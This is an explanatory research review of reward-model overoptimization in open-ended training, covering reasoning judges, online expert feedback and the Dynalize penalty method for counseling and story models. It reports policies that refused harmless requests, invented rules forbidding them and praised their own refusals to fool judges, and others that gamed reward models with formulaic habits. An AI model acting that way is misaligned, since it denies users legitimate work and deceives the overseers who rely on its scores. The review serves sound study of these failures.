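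The method needs no human labels because it assumes that an answer is bad if it is unusual and two reward models disagree sharply about it. That assumption is safe for gibberish, but in fiction or philosophy, an unusual answer that divides judges might be the most original one. Labeling it as worse would teach the reward model to prefer conventional work. Experts would therefore have to check the pairs, which would remove much of the cost advantage. The search also misses any mistake that both reward models make.

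### Judges that reason before they score

By 2026, developers could also use judges that write out a long chain of reasoning before giving a score. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested whether such judges resist hacking. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They trained smaller judges on its scores, from 0 to 9, and used those judges to train policies with GRPO. Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. Most of those that reasoned had also learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning.

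The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge as Krippendorff's alpha, multiplied by 100.

| Judge used as the reward | Agreement with gold judge | Gold judge's scores for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 8B, reasoning, not trained to imitate the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Failed to stay high |
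| 4B, reasoning, trained to imitate it | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
| 8B, reasoning, trained to imitate it | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

Whenever policies were trained against a judge that scored without reasoning, their gold scores rose and then fell. Larger judges of this kind produced a higher peak and a later fall, but neither larger size nor a KL penalty prevented the fall. A judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed test set did not predict whether gold scores would stay high. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge slightly less than the 14B judge without reasoning did, yet only the policies trained against the 4B judge kept high gold scores.

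The best reasoning judges only appear to solve the problem, because the policies trained with them earned high scores by deceiving the judge rather than by giving better answers. Their scores grew slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, so Liu and colleagues read the answers. One policy, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, had stopped doing what users asked. It refused harmless requests, invented a rule that forbade them, and added text praising the refusal. The researchers found this strategy throughout the more than 100 answers they inspected.

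The gold judge kept giving high scores even after the researchers added warnings about such tricks to its instructions. The strategy also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. The policy, a small model that refused to write, scored 89.6% on the creative writing portion of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compared answers. It ranked above Gemini 2.5 and just behind OpenAI's o3.

The smaller judges probably learned the gold judge's weaknesses as well as its standards by imitating its reasoning. Answers that fooled a smaller judge would then fool the gold judge too, which would explain why the gold scores never fell. Gao and colleagues warned in 2022 that their laws might break down once policies could manipulate a reward model, which the models in their own experiments were too weak to do. Liu and colleagues' result looks like an early case of that breakdown.

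### How far a simulated judge stands in for experts

A simulated judge lets researchers measure the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels, but not the gap between those labels and real quality, because the setup defines the labels as correct. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this as the main limitation of their work.

One example from the experiment shows the difference. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers according to a proxy was "A sponge", which is correct. The gold model gave it 0.48. The best of 30,000 answers was a description of a pothole, and the gold model gave that 0.55. Because the experiment defined quality as the gold model's score, the pothole answer counted as better than "A sponge".

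Gold models can have the same flaws as the reward models they are meant to check. Bukharin and colleagues used NVIDIA's Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold standard in their simulations, then attacked it in a separate experiment, where it rewarded gibberish in the middle of long answers. Four human annotators confirmed that the attack had fooled it in 83% of cases. With Llama 3 405B, a much larger general model, as the judge, only 24% were confirmed. Its verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the order of the answers was swapped, which explains some of the gap, but a curve based on its verdicts would still have missed many failures that people noticed.

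The similarity between the proxy and gold models matters as much as their size. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated the same policies with a large reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxy and with PaLM 2, a general model not trained on those data. Evaluation with PaLM 2 revealed more reward hacking. A gold model that resembles the proxy is therefore likely to make training look safer than it is.

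Simulated inconsistency is also simpler than the real kind. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random. Aouad and colleagues made reversals more likely when two answers had similar scores, which is more realistic. Neither method reproduces the disagreement among Jafari and colleagues' three psychiatrists, who applied different standards to the same replies. Random mistakes average out as the dataset grows, but when experts persistently disagree, there is no single gold score to plot. For counseling, there might be a separate curve for each psychiatrist, and the policy could be past its peak by one psychiatrist's standard while still improving by another's.

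Using people instead of the gold model would not necessarily measure true quality either. If a policy learns to persuade its evaluators, as Wen and colleagues' policy did, their ratings will keep rising, as the gold judge's scores did in Liu and colleagues' experiment.

Developers of open-ended systems can therefore expect quality to rise and then fall, but they can't use a simulation to locate the peak. They can cheaply compare training methods with a simulated judge, preferably one from a different model family than the reward model, and have experts read answers from several stages of the real run. When the failure is obvious, reading answers takes far less time than measuring a small change in preference. Liu and colleagues needed only about 100 answers to discover that their best-scoring policy was refusing to work. Experts reading answers would find it much harder to notice that a counseling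 policy had learned to sound slightly more understanding than it is.

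## Renewing the reward model with fresh feedback during training

A reward model trained before reinforcement learning starts has learned only from early models' answers. During training, developers can have the experts judge the policy's current answers and use those judgments to update the reward model, before the policy has exploited the reward model's mistakes for long. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version of this method, in which software learned Atari games from people's comparisons of short clips, collected throughout training. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start, the software playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally indefinitely.

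In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) asked how few expert judgments this approach needs if the expert also explains each judgment in writing. In all their results, "the expert" is a stronger language model, not a human.

### Two tasks and a simulated expert

In the first task, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote 1,000-word stories on topics of one to five words. The expert, Claude Opus 4.1, wrote a detailed critique of each story and then scored it from 0 to 100. It was instructed to demand logical coherence and discourage clichés and explicit philosophical musings. When it graded the same story repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points.

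In the second task, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for AI alignment research and planned the best first experiment, which one researcher should be able to finish in about a week. The roughly 360 proposals came from two training programs for safety researchers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored the plans on a scale where 50 meant the work of a median alignment researcher. Research planning is one of the uses the LMCA team intends for its argument ratings.

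In both tasks, the reward model began as the same model as the policy, prompted to grade, so it was much weaker than the expert.

### Performance gap recovered

To find out how much improvement was possible, Ye and Benton first trained each policy directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 graded answers. The average score rose by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans before the policies began to produce nearly the same answer every time, at which point the researchers stopped. They then expressed every other method's gain as a share of that one, which they call the performance gap recovered:

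performance gap recovered = (score with the method − starting score) / (score with direct training − starting score)

Suppose the untrained policy's stories average 30 points and direct training raises the average to 69. A method that reaches 50 has recovered 20 of the 39 points, or 51% of the gap. This measure comes from research on whether strong models can learn from weaker ones. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains that the gap in that research starts at the weak supervisor's performance, whereas Ye and Benton start it at the performance of the untrained policy.

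The same percentage can mean quite different gains. Recovering 35% of the gap means about 14 points for stories but only 6 for plans. A recovery of 100% means that the expert model scores the answers as highly as those produced after direct training. It doesn't measure whether people would like them as much.

### Updating the prompt

The cheapest way to update a reward model is to change its grading prompt. Ye and Benton's main procedure works as follows:

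1. The current policy writes new answers, and the expert grades them in writing.
2. The expert model reads ten of these gradings alongside the reward model's own attempts, and writes a rubric to correct the differences. It does this up to 20 times.
3. The researchers test each rubric on several hundred other graded answers and keep the three that agree best with the expert. The reward is the average of the three.
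4. The policy trains for 50 steps.
5. The expert grades 100 new answers. If its scores have not fallen significantly, training continues for another 50 steps. If they have, the policy has started to overoptimize, and the procedure returns to step 1.

The frequent checks are necessary because Ye and Benton found overoptimization hard to reverse. Most of the expert's work went into these checks and into testing candidate rubrics. A rubric for stories draws on only 10 graded examples, but choosing among the candidates takes 800.

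For stories, the rubrics recovered up to 35% of the gap with about 3,000 expert gradings, one-fiftieth as many as direct training used. Nearly all the improvement came before the second update. For research plans, the rubrics did no better than an untrained Haiku given the expert's own grading instructions. Haiku was evidently a good enough judge that written guidance added little.

Putting complete graded examples into the prompt worked worse than rubrics. A reward model prompted with the same five examples for every topic could agree well with the expert at first, but the policy learned to exploit it sooner. Using separate examples for each story topic recovered about 35%, but the same approach did not help with research plans.

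### Training on the expert's written grading

The other way to update the reward model is to fine-tune it. Ye and Benton trained it to reproduce the expert's whole written grading, including the critique, the deliberation about the score and the score. They then ran reinforcement learning for several hundred steps, collected gradings of the policy's latest answers, fine-tuned the reward model on those gradings and resumed reinforcement learning. These reward models were robust enough that they updated them at fixed intervals instead of checking for overoptimization.

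The table compares the methods. The sample figures are relative to direct training on the expert's scores.

| Reward model | Stories: gap recovered | Stories: expert samples | Plans: gap recovered | Plans: expert samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, with the expert's instructions | 8% | Only for checks | 39% | Only for checks |
| Rubrics | Up to 35% | 1/50 | About 35% | 1/30 |
| Examples for each topic | About 35% | About 1/30 | None | – |
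| Fine-tuned on full gradings, small run | About 80% | 1/20 | 100% | 1/10 |
| Fine-tuned on full gradings, large run | 100% | 1/3 | 100% | More than 1/10 |

The small run for stories started with 3,000 gradings and added 1,500 at each update, while the large one started with 20,000 and added 10,000. Fine-tuning needs a big first batch because training on only a few gradings made the reward model agree with the expert less than before any training. The small runs fell short partly because training became unstable in later rounds, which Ye and Benton think better settings might fix. They ran each method only once or twice, so small differences between methods mean little.

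These savings are relative to having human experts grade 100,000 stories, which nobody would pay for. A developer would more likely compare the method with an ordinary reward model trained on the same number of labels.

### Written reasons or bare scores

Ye and Benton made a version of that comparison for stories. They trained a scalar reward model on as many graded stories as the large run used, with the expert's scores but not the critiques.

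The policy overoptimized against this reward model within 200 steps of every update. Each batch of new scores sharply improved the reward model's agreement with the expert on the policy's current stories, but it collapsed again as the policy changed. In the large run with written gradings, the policy trained for 800 steps between updates and still recovered the whole gap.

A score of 62 is compatible with many explanations, including superficial ones such as the story's length. A critique that faults the ending and the dialogue eliminates most of them. Another experiment supports this explanation. Ye and Benton showed the reward model the expert's critique of a story, without the score, and had it write its own grading. They discarded gradings that mentioned the critique and trained the model to write the rest without seeing the critique. The resulting reward model recovered about 80% of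 the gap, the same as full gradings did with the same amount of data, so the expert's scores were apparently unnecessary.

But the two kinds of reward model also differ in how they grade: one writes a critique of each new story before grading it, while the other computes a number immediately. The first may last longer because of this extra reasoning and not because of what it learned. Liu and colleagues found that their reasoning judges held up only if they had learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning. Among those that had, judges whose reasoning averaged 43 tokens did worse than those that averaged 982. Both the content of the training data and the amount of reasoning seem to matter.

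Liu and colleagues' policies eventually fooled the gold judge too. The same could have happened in Ye and Benton's experiments, because their reward models also learned to reason like the model that later evaluated the stories. Ye and Benton report no human ratings of the stories or plans that would help check this.

Frequent updates may be able to replace written reasons. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, used only choices between two answers, but updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 choices. A large reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated the human making these choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, their policy matched one trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. They also project a thousandfold saving at a million choices, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

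Part of their gain came from choosing which pairs of answers to ask people about. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 answers, and an ensemble of 100 small networks predicted which answer in each pair people would choose. The researchers then asked for a choice on the pair where the predictions varied most. For a prompt that asked for the sentiment of a sentence, a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" was informative, but one between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." was useless. Ye and Benton tried similar ways to select stories for their prompts and found no benefit. This may be because a prompt can hold only five or ten examples, and two rubrics written from the same examples already differed more than the selection methods did.

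The two studies are compatible. Ye and Benton's policy trained on 8 prompts per step, so it took up to 1,600 prompts to exploit a score-only reward model. Asghari and colleagues would have updated their reward model at least a dozen times over that many prompts. However, the same simulator supplied the choices they used for training and judged their results, so exploiting the simulator's errors would have counted as progress.

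### Why agreement on advantages predicts improvement

To test whether a reward model is good enough before using it in a training run, Ye and Benton compute two sets of advantages for the same answers, one from the reward model's scores and one from the expert's, and measure the correlation between them. A short derivation shows why this correlation should predict improvement.

The policy's expected expert score on a prompt is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times the expert's score for it. If training changes the probabilities slightly, the expected score changes by

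change in expert score = Σ (change in probability × expert's score)

As an approximation, reinforcement learning changes each probability in proportion to its current size and to the advantage that the reward model gives the answer:

change in probability ≈ η × probability × reward model's advantage

where η is a small step size. Substituting this into the first formula gives

change in expert score ≈ η × average of (reward model's advantage × expert's score)

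Because the reward model's advantages average zero, subtracting the expert's mean score from each of the expert's scores doesn't change their average product with those advantages. The subtraction turns the expert's scores into advantages too, so the average product equals the correlation between the two sets of advantages times their standard deviations. If the correlation is positive, a small training step should raise the expert's score.

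Suppose the policy writes each of these four stories with a probability of 25%.

| Story | Reward model's score | Its advantage | Expert's score | Expert's advantage | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +2 | 70 | +15 | 30 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 60 | +5 | 0 |
| C | 7 | +1 | 50 | −5 | −5 |
| D | 3 | −3 | 40 | −15 | 45 |

The average product is 17.5, and the correlation is 0.84. With η at 0.02, the probabilities become 26%, 25%, 25.5% and 23.5%. The expected expert score rises by 0.02 × 17.5 = 0.35, from 55 to 55.35. Story C becomes more likely even though the expert disliked it, but the changes to A and D outweigh this.

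Ye and Benton compute the correlation separately for each prompt and then average the results. If they pooled the prompts, the correlation could be high just because the reward model and the expert both give higher scores to stories on certain topics, which does not help a policy that has to write on the topic it is given.

A correlation also doesn't measure how widely the scores vary. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training against a reward model can be extremely slow if it gives a policy's answers nearly equal scores, even if it ranks them perfectly. This may help explain why later rubrics helped little. By then the stories were earning almost the maximum reward, so few differences were left to learn from.

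### Where the prediction fails

The derivation holds for one small step from the current policy, but a training run takes hundreds. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking as what happens when a reward correlates with true quality on the starting policy's behavior, but optimizing it produces a worse policy than the starting one. In one of the paper's simulations, higher average vehicle speed went with shorter commutes as long as cars behaved like human drivers. A policy rewarded for speed made its cars block the on-ramps, so traffic already on the highway flowed freely while other cars waited to enter.

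They also proved how much a correlation of r can guarantee. With gains measured in standard deviations,

true gain ≥ (gain in reward − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

where χ² measures how far the policy has moved. It resembles KL divergence but grows much faster when the policy produces things the starting policy almost never did. Take a correlation of 0.6. If the reward rises by 1 and χ² is 1, the true gain is at least 0.33. If the reward rises by 1.5 but χ² reaches 4, the bound drops to −0.17, and the policy may have become worse.

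Ye and Benton saw the prediction fail in later rounds with rubrics, when the expert's scores sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive. A more exact estimate, computed from the model's gradients during training, also predicted improvement most of the time when scores were falling. Around step 560 of one run, it predicted a decline, but a far smaller one than occurred. Ye and Benton suggest that bad changes are more abrupt than good ones. A policy that starts producing incoherent text, invented facts or excessively long answers can lose many points at once, which a formula for small steps cannot predict.

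The correlation at the start of training also failed to identify the most robust reward models. The researchers took the reward models from successive rounds of fine-tuning and used each to train a new policy from scratch. All agreed with the expert about equally well near the starting policy, but a few hundred steps later, those from later rounds agreed more. The first, which had only seen stories from the untrained policy, did not recover the full gap, but the second and third did. Their success is encouraging, because *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that a reward model updated alongside one policy may not work for a new one.

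The correlation is still useful for comparing reward models made in the same way, because rubrics that agreed better with the expert usually led to better policies. But measuring it well takes about a thousand expert gradings. If the true correlation is 0.4, an estimate from 100 independent samples has a standard error of about 0.08, and one from 800 has about 0.03. Candidate rubrics differed by around 0.1, so with 100 samples a developer would often choose the wrong one.

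### Replacing the simulated expert with people

The small run for stories used roughly 7,500 gradings. If a writer needs 20 minutes to read, criticize and score a story, those gradings would take 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The large run would take about eight years. Measuring the correlation once would take about 270 hours.

Training would also have to wait while ten writers, working at the same pace, each spent 50 hours grading the 1,500 stories for one update. Having experts grade continuously during training avoids the wait but creates other problems, as OpenAI found in an early experiment with paid labelers. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports that a bug in any part of the system stopped everything, and that by the time the team identified a careless labeler, the reward model had often already trained on some of that person's work.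 The paper recommends collecting labels in batches, much as Ye and Benton do between rounds of fine-tuning. Meta did this for *Llama 2* (2023), with 14 weekly batches and more than a million comparisons.

Fresh human labels are not always worth this trouble, and a policy that changes little during training may not need a new reward model. In the 2019 experiment, labelers compared summaries from a policy trained with continuous feedback to summaries from a policy trained only with labels on the starting model's outputs. They preferred the first policy's summaries about 65% of the time. The two approaches tied on short story continuations meant to be cheerful or vivid.

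Human judgments are also less consistent than a single model's. In the 2017 Atari experiments, training on human comparisons often worked only about as well as training on 40% fewer simulated ones. The researchers suggested that mistakes, disagreement between contractors and uneven working hours might explain the gap. Opus 4.1's scores vary too, but around one standard, while professional writers can differ in both taste and strictness. Having one writer grade all the stories on a topic removes differences in strictness from the advantages, but not differences in taste.

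Written feedback could make such differences easier to handle. The 2019 paper proposed asking labelers to describe a problem instead of choosing the best answer, because two people who disagree about the worst fault may still agree that both faults are real. Written feedback may also stay informative for longer as a model improves, because an expert who cannot choose between two good stories can still say what is wrong with each. As Llama 2 improved, annotators were unsure or saw a negligible difference in a growing share of comparisons.

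The experiment in which the reward model learned from critiques alone is the most relevant to human experts, who are unlikely to write out their deliberations as methodically as Opus does. It suggests that ordinary comments might be enough, because the reward model generates its own reasoning. But Opus's critiques are long and specific, and Haiku probably learns more easily from a larger Claude model than from a person. Nobody has yet shown that a reward model can learn as much from a short note by a human expert, such as a novelist.

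Updating the reward without experts would be cheaper. In *EvoRS* (2026), an AI designer repeatedly revises the reward system after examining the policy's latest answers and their scores. This reduced reward hacking in creative writing and roleplay, while a fixed reward system became unreliable even when comprehensive. But such updates add no new information about what experts value. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also warns that a policy and an evaluator that adapt to each other can settle into a new form of reward hacking that is harder to see.

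## Clinical psychologists' preferences as the reward for a counseling model

Ye and Benton used a language model in place of a human expert in their experiments. Baldo and colleagues trained a reward model on the judgments of clinical psychologists and used it in a full run of reinforcement learning. Four of the paper's five authors work at Sword Health, a company that sells AI mental health care.

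### The reward model, the policy and the benchmark

The team trained a Bradley–Terry reward model on about 30,000 samples, using preferences derived from the psychologists' annotations. It was 78.5% accurate on test pairs.

The policy was Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a chat model that the team had fine-tuned further for clinical appropriateness. It read part of a counseling conversation and wrote the counselor's next reply. The conversations came from a private collection of 10,000 that the team had anonymized. In each of the 200 training steps, the policy wrote 16 replies to each of 32 conversations, so the reward model scored about 102,000 replies in all.

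To estimate true quality, Baldo's team used *MindEval* (Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark developed with clinical psychologists. One language model plays a patient with a detailed life history, the model under test plays the counselor, and a third model grades the whole conversation from 1 to 6 on five criteria. In the original study, the best of the 12 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 3.83. Baldo's team used all 50 patient profiles and had GLM 5.2, a large general model, act as both patient and grader.

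### Six replies in ten begin with "Okay"

The reward rose throughout training, but the MindEval score peaked at 3.69 and then fell to an average of 3.39 over the last 50 steps. About half of the drop came from one criterion, the quality of "AI-specific" communication, which lowers the score for robotic language, repeated phrases and formulaic replies.

The share of replies that opened with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. Replies also became longer, and many ended with a question that offered two options. Baldo and colleagues point out that such habits can be harmless in a single reply and become a problem only when they appear everywhere. A reward model that scores one reply at a time cannot detect this repetition. If psychologists slightly preferred replies that began with a brief acknowledgment, the reward model would score each such reply slightly higher, no matter how many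 others began the same way.

Some individual replies were also worse. One client mentioned meeting their wife after a dental appointment and going for ice cream. The trained policy praised how the client had "framed" this, asked what the wife was like on "that first date", and offered to talk about family or something else instead. Nothing in the message suggested a first date. Another client admitted that irritation had "kinda" taken over. The policy responded with a summary of the client's week, a reminder of a family brunch that morning and three techniques to choose from.

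A psychologist might reasonably prefer that second reply to a thin one because it is more thorough. But one of the psychologists who graded conversations for Pombal and colleagues warned that giving a severely depressed patient four options could cause "analysis paralysis".

### Stories about the galaxy

The team ran the same experiment on short stories, using a public reward model trained on readers' preferences rather than experts'. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *LitBench*, built its training set of 43,827 pairs from a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to prompts and readers vote for their favorites. Both stories in a pair had at least 10 votes, and their totals differed by at least 25%. The winner was always the later post, so it had not won by being online longer. The longer story won in 65% of pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted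 the winner.

The reward model was 78% accurate on new pairs of human stories, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best general model tested. It was much weaker on AI-written stories. When GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each prompt, crowdworkers preferred the reward model's top choice to its bottom choice only 56.4% of the time. It also did no better than chance (47.8%) on Chakrabarty and colleagues' LAMP test of edited AI text. A policy trained against this reward model was therefore producing a kind of text the reward model had not been trained on, starting from the first step.

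The reward again rose throughout training. The policy's score on EQ-Bench Creative Writing, where a language model grades stories, peaked at 58.9 out of 100 and then fell to 56.0. By the end, almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

Training also changed the reasoning that the policy wrote before each story, although the reward model never scored it. The share of reasoning texts that named the Reddit forum rose from 1% to 59%. Baldo and colleagues explain that the final answer depends on the reasoning before it, so habits that earn reward in answers can spread to the reasoning. The policy may have learned to consider the forum's readers in its reasoning because this led to stories that the reward model scored highly. Developers read such reasoning to detect misbehavior, and it is less informative if it becomes formulaic.

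### Dynalize: writing penalties during training

The team's remedy, Dynalize, keeps the psychologists' reward model but subtracts points for habits that emerge during training. It works as follows:

1. Every five steps, GLM 5.2 reads 32 recent answers, two from each of 16 prompts. It sees the reward model's scores and which answers were above average for their prompt.
2. It looks for a flaw that the high-scoring answers share and describes it so that a judge can check for it in a single answer. The flaw must appear in answers to at least two prompts.
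3. A second check discards the proposal if an existing penalty already covers it. Each round adds at most one penalty.
4. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, checks every new answer for all the active penalties.
5. A penalty is dropped once none of the sampled answers trigger it.

The proposals and updates run in the background, so training does not have to stop for them. The reward for answer y to prompt x is

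r(x, y) = reward model's score − λ × number of penalties triggered

with λ set to 0.5. Suppose the policy writes four replies to the client who has stopped answering her friends' calls. Reply A opens with "Okay, so" and asks two separate questions, which triggers two penalties. Its reward is 1.8 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.8.

| Reply | Reward model's score | Penalties | Final reward | Advantage without penalties | Advantage with penalties |
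|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.8 | 2 | 0.8 | +0.55 | −0.20 |
| B | 1.4 | 0 | 1.4 | +0.15 | +0.40 |
| C | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | −0.05 | +0.20 |
| D | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.65 | −0.40 |

Reply A goes from the most encouraged reply to a discouraged one. To get the same reward as a reply with no penalties, it would have to score one point higher, meaning the reward model would have to predict that psychologists prefer it 73% of the time.

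Dynalize has to catch a habit while some answers still lack it, because a penalty that applies to every answer in a group cancels out of the advantages. If 99% of a policy's answers shared a habit, all 16 answers to a prompt would show it about 85% of the time, and those groups would provide no training signal against it.

In the counseling run, Dynalize found 20 bad habits. It added penalties for telling clients what they had realized before they said so (step 5), asking several questions at once (step 37), and using filler openings (step 47). The opening "Okay" spread just as it had without Dynalize until a penalty covered it explicitly. Over 90% of replies from the policy trained without penalties had at least one of the 20 habits, and the average was more than four per reply. With Dynalize, the average was below two.

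In the story run, the 15 penalties included ones for inflated, planet-scale stakes, garbled text, and stories of well over 2,000 words with repeated epilogues. LitBench had excluded stories longer than 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words. The policy was therefore writing stories longer than any in the reward model's training data, even though the training pairs had been balanced for length.

| Task | Reward | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at end | Reward model's score at end |
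|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counseling (1–6) | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 1.00 |
| Counseling (1–6) | Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 0.92 |
| Stories (0–100) | Reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 | 12.19 |
| Stories (0–100) | Dynalize | 62.1 | 60.8 | 10.93 |

In counseling, the penalties barely lowered the average score from the reward model. The policy trained without penalties scored only 0.08 higher, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 52%. The exploits had spread through most replies for this very small gain. In the story run the gap was 1.26, which corresponds to 78%, so the reward model much more strongly rewarded the features that the penalties removed.

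Dynalize slowed the decline in counseling but may not have stopped it, since the score fell from a peak of 3.92 to 3.80 at step 200. Dynalize was still adding penalties at step 187.

It can catch a common habit, such as opening with "Okay", but it can also miss rare ones. A fault that appears in 5% of replies has about a 47% chance of turning up under two different prompts in a sample of 32, and a fault that appears in 1% has about a 4% chance. Dangerous advice given to one client in a hundred might therefore go unnoticed for many rounds.

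### Are the penalties right?

Each penalty replaces part of the psychologists' judgment with a language model's opinion. Baldo and colleagues do not report that psychologists reviewed the list, and some entries are debatable. One forbids spending three or more sentences restating what the client said before asking a question. Restating a client's words is a standard way for a counselor to show understanding, though it can be tedious at that length. The judge sees only one reply and its conversation, so it penalizes a habit equally whether the model uses it rarely or often across conversations, even though the original concern was overuse.

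The check for duplicates also missed several similar penalties. Five of the 20 concern unrequested explanations of why a symptom matters or why an exercise works. A reply that triggered all five would lose 2.5 points, which is large compared with the average score of about 1. MindEval's grading guide gives credit for accurate explanations of this kind when they suit the client. A psychologist might therefore want fewer and shorter explanations, but these penalties could train the policy to give almost none.

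### Longer conversations did not prevent hacking

In the main experiment, the policy wrote one reply to someone else's conversation. The team suspected that it might behave better if it continued its own conversations, because the reward model would then see its earlier replies and might give a lower score to a fourth "Okay" in a row.

In a multi-turn test, DeepSeek 4.1 Flash played the client while the policy wrote up to four replies. The reward model scored each reply given the conversation so far, and the average score was the reward for the whole exchange. Much as before, the MindEval score rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. Dynalize found some of the same habits, including stacked questions and questions with built-in options, and new ones such as unearned praise and a ritual closing question. With Dynalize's penalties, the MindEval score stayed high.

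Showing a reward model the repetition helps only if the model has learned to score repetition lower. If the psychologists mostly judged replies in conversations with human counselors or less repetitive models, their labels would contain little evidence of how much they dislike the same opening used four times. Averaging also weakens the penalty, because a reply that scores one point lower reduces the reward for a four-reply exchange by only a quarter of a point, and the algorithm spreads that reduction over all four replies.

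The experiment shows that letting the policy talk to a simulated client is not enough when the reward model scores one reply at a time. It doesn't rule out a benefit from training on much longer conversations or from asking psychologists to judge whole sessions.

### Retraining on known exploits did not prevent it either

Dynalize produces a list of exploits with thousands of examples, which seem ideal for repairing the reward model. The team made about 15,000 new preference pairs from replies written during training, each pair answering the same prompt. The preferred reply triggered no penalties and scored in the top quarter under the original reward model, while the rejected reply triggered at least one penalty. The team added these pairs to the original 30,000 samples, trained a new reward model and started again.

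Retraining barely changed the reward model's accuracy on the test set, and a new policy trained against it again improved on MindEval before declining. Dynalize found 15 penalties in this setting, which Baldo and colleagues describe as mostly different from the original ones. They conclude that a policy is likely to find new exploits no matter how many a developer corrects.

Some of the penalties were new, including one for replies of a word or two, such as "Night." The retrained model may have favored these because so many of the rejected replies had been too long. But at least five of the 15 penalties closely match ones on the original list: two for asking several questions at once, two for restating the client's words and one for long clinical explanations. The retraining therefore seems to have left some of the old exploits in place and failed to prevent new ones.

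The way the team chose the pairs may explain why old exploits survived. Every preferred reply already had a high score, so the original reward model must have ranked many of the pairs correctly, and pairs that a model already ranks correctly produce only small corrections. If penalties were unrelated to scores, the original model would have ranked about seven pairs in eight correctly. The true share was probably lower because exploits tend to raise the score.

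Bukharin and colleagues, whose adversarial pairs did delay the decline in quality, chose them more strictly, using only pairs in which the reward model they were attacking had scored the worse answer higher. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but they suggest that 15,000 examples of a bad habit can help less than 1,000 examples of the reward model's actual mistakes.

Retraining may have improved the reward model even though its accuracy did not change. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026), an adversarially trained reward model fitted ordinary held-out data worse than the standard one but produced better policies, according to a language model judge.

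Retraining the reward model repeatedly may also work better than retraining it once. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) found in simulations that overoptimization tended to shrink over successive rounds of updated feedback. Baldo's team retrained once, with new labels that came from a language model's penalties and the old reward model's scores. No psychologist compared the new pairs, so the experiment doesn't test whether new expert judgments would have helped.

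Still, the result fits a wider pattern. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that five high-quality reward models still had biases related to length, overconfidence and flattery, despite earlier efforts to remove them. A simple adjustment to a model's internals reduced some of these biases but not others.

### How good is the evidence?

No human graded the policies in any of these experiments. The decline and the recovery are both changes in scores from language models.

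Pombal and colleagues tested their grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 60 conversations that four psychologists had also rated. When two psychologists judged which of two models had done better with the same patient, they agreed 61% of the time on average, compared with about 50% for guessing. Psychiatrists also disagree widely about individual replies. The grader agreed with individual psychologists 66% of the time, so it was about as reliable as another psychologist.

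Baldo's team also changed the test. To save money, they replaced Claude with GLM 5.2, halved the conversations to 10 turns and used a version of the instructions with guidelines on length. The policy trained without penalties wrote longer replies, so those guidelines may explain part of its decline.

GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the conversations, so its grades may have favored responses that matched its own preferences. To check, the team had two other models, Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, grade the same conversations. In both models' grades, the policy without penalties again peaked and then declined. Dynalize finished ahead by 0.46 points in Kimi-K3's grades and 0.64 in DeepSeek's, compared with 0.45 in GLM 5.2's.

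Another overlap remains, between the instructions for proposing penalties and the criteria that all three graders used. The instructions list stacked questions, formulaic openings and templated structure as typical exploits, and MindEval's criterion for AI-specific communication lowers scores for much the same things.

| MindEval criterion | Reward model only, best checkpoint | Reward model only, end | Dynalize, end |
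|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical accuracy and competence | 3.66 | 3.54 | 3.73 |
| Ethical and professional conduct | 4.13 | 3.98 | 4.32 |
| Assessment and response | 3.60 | 3.37 | 3.72 |
| Therapeutic relationship | 3.76 | 3.51 | 3.79 |
| AI-specific communication | 3.29 | 2.52 | 3.66 |

At the end of training, Dynalize was ahead on every criterion, but half of its total lead came from the last one. The best checkpoint of the ordinary run is a harder comparison, since a developer could have stopped training there. Dynalize led that checkpoint by 0.37 points on AI-specific communication, but by only 0.07 on clinical accuracy and 0.03 on the therapeutic relationship. The penalties clearly made the replies less formulaic, but the evidence that they improved the counseling is much weaker.

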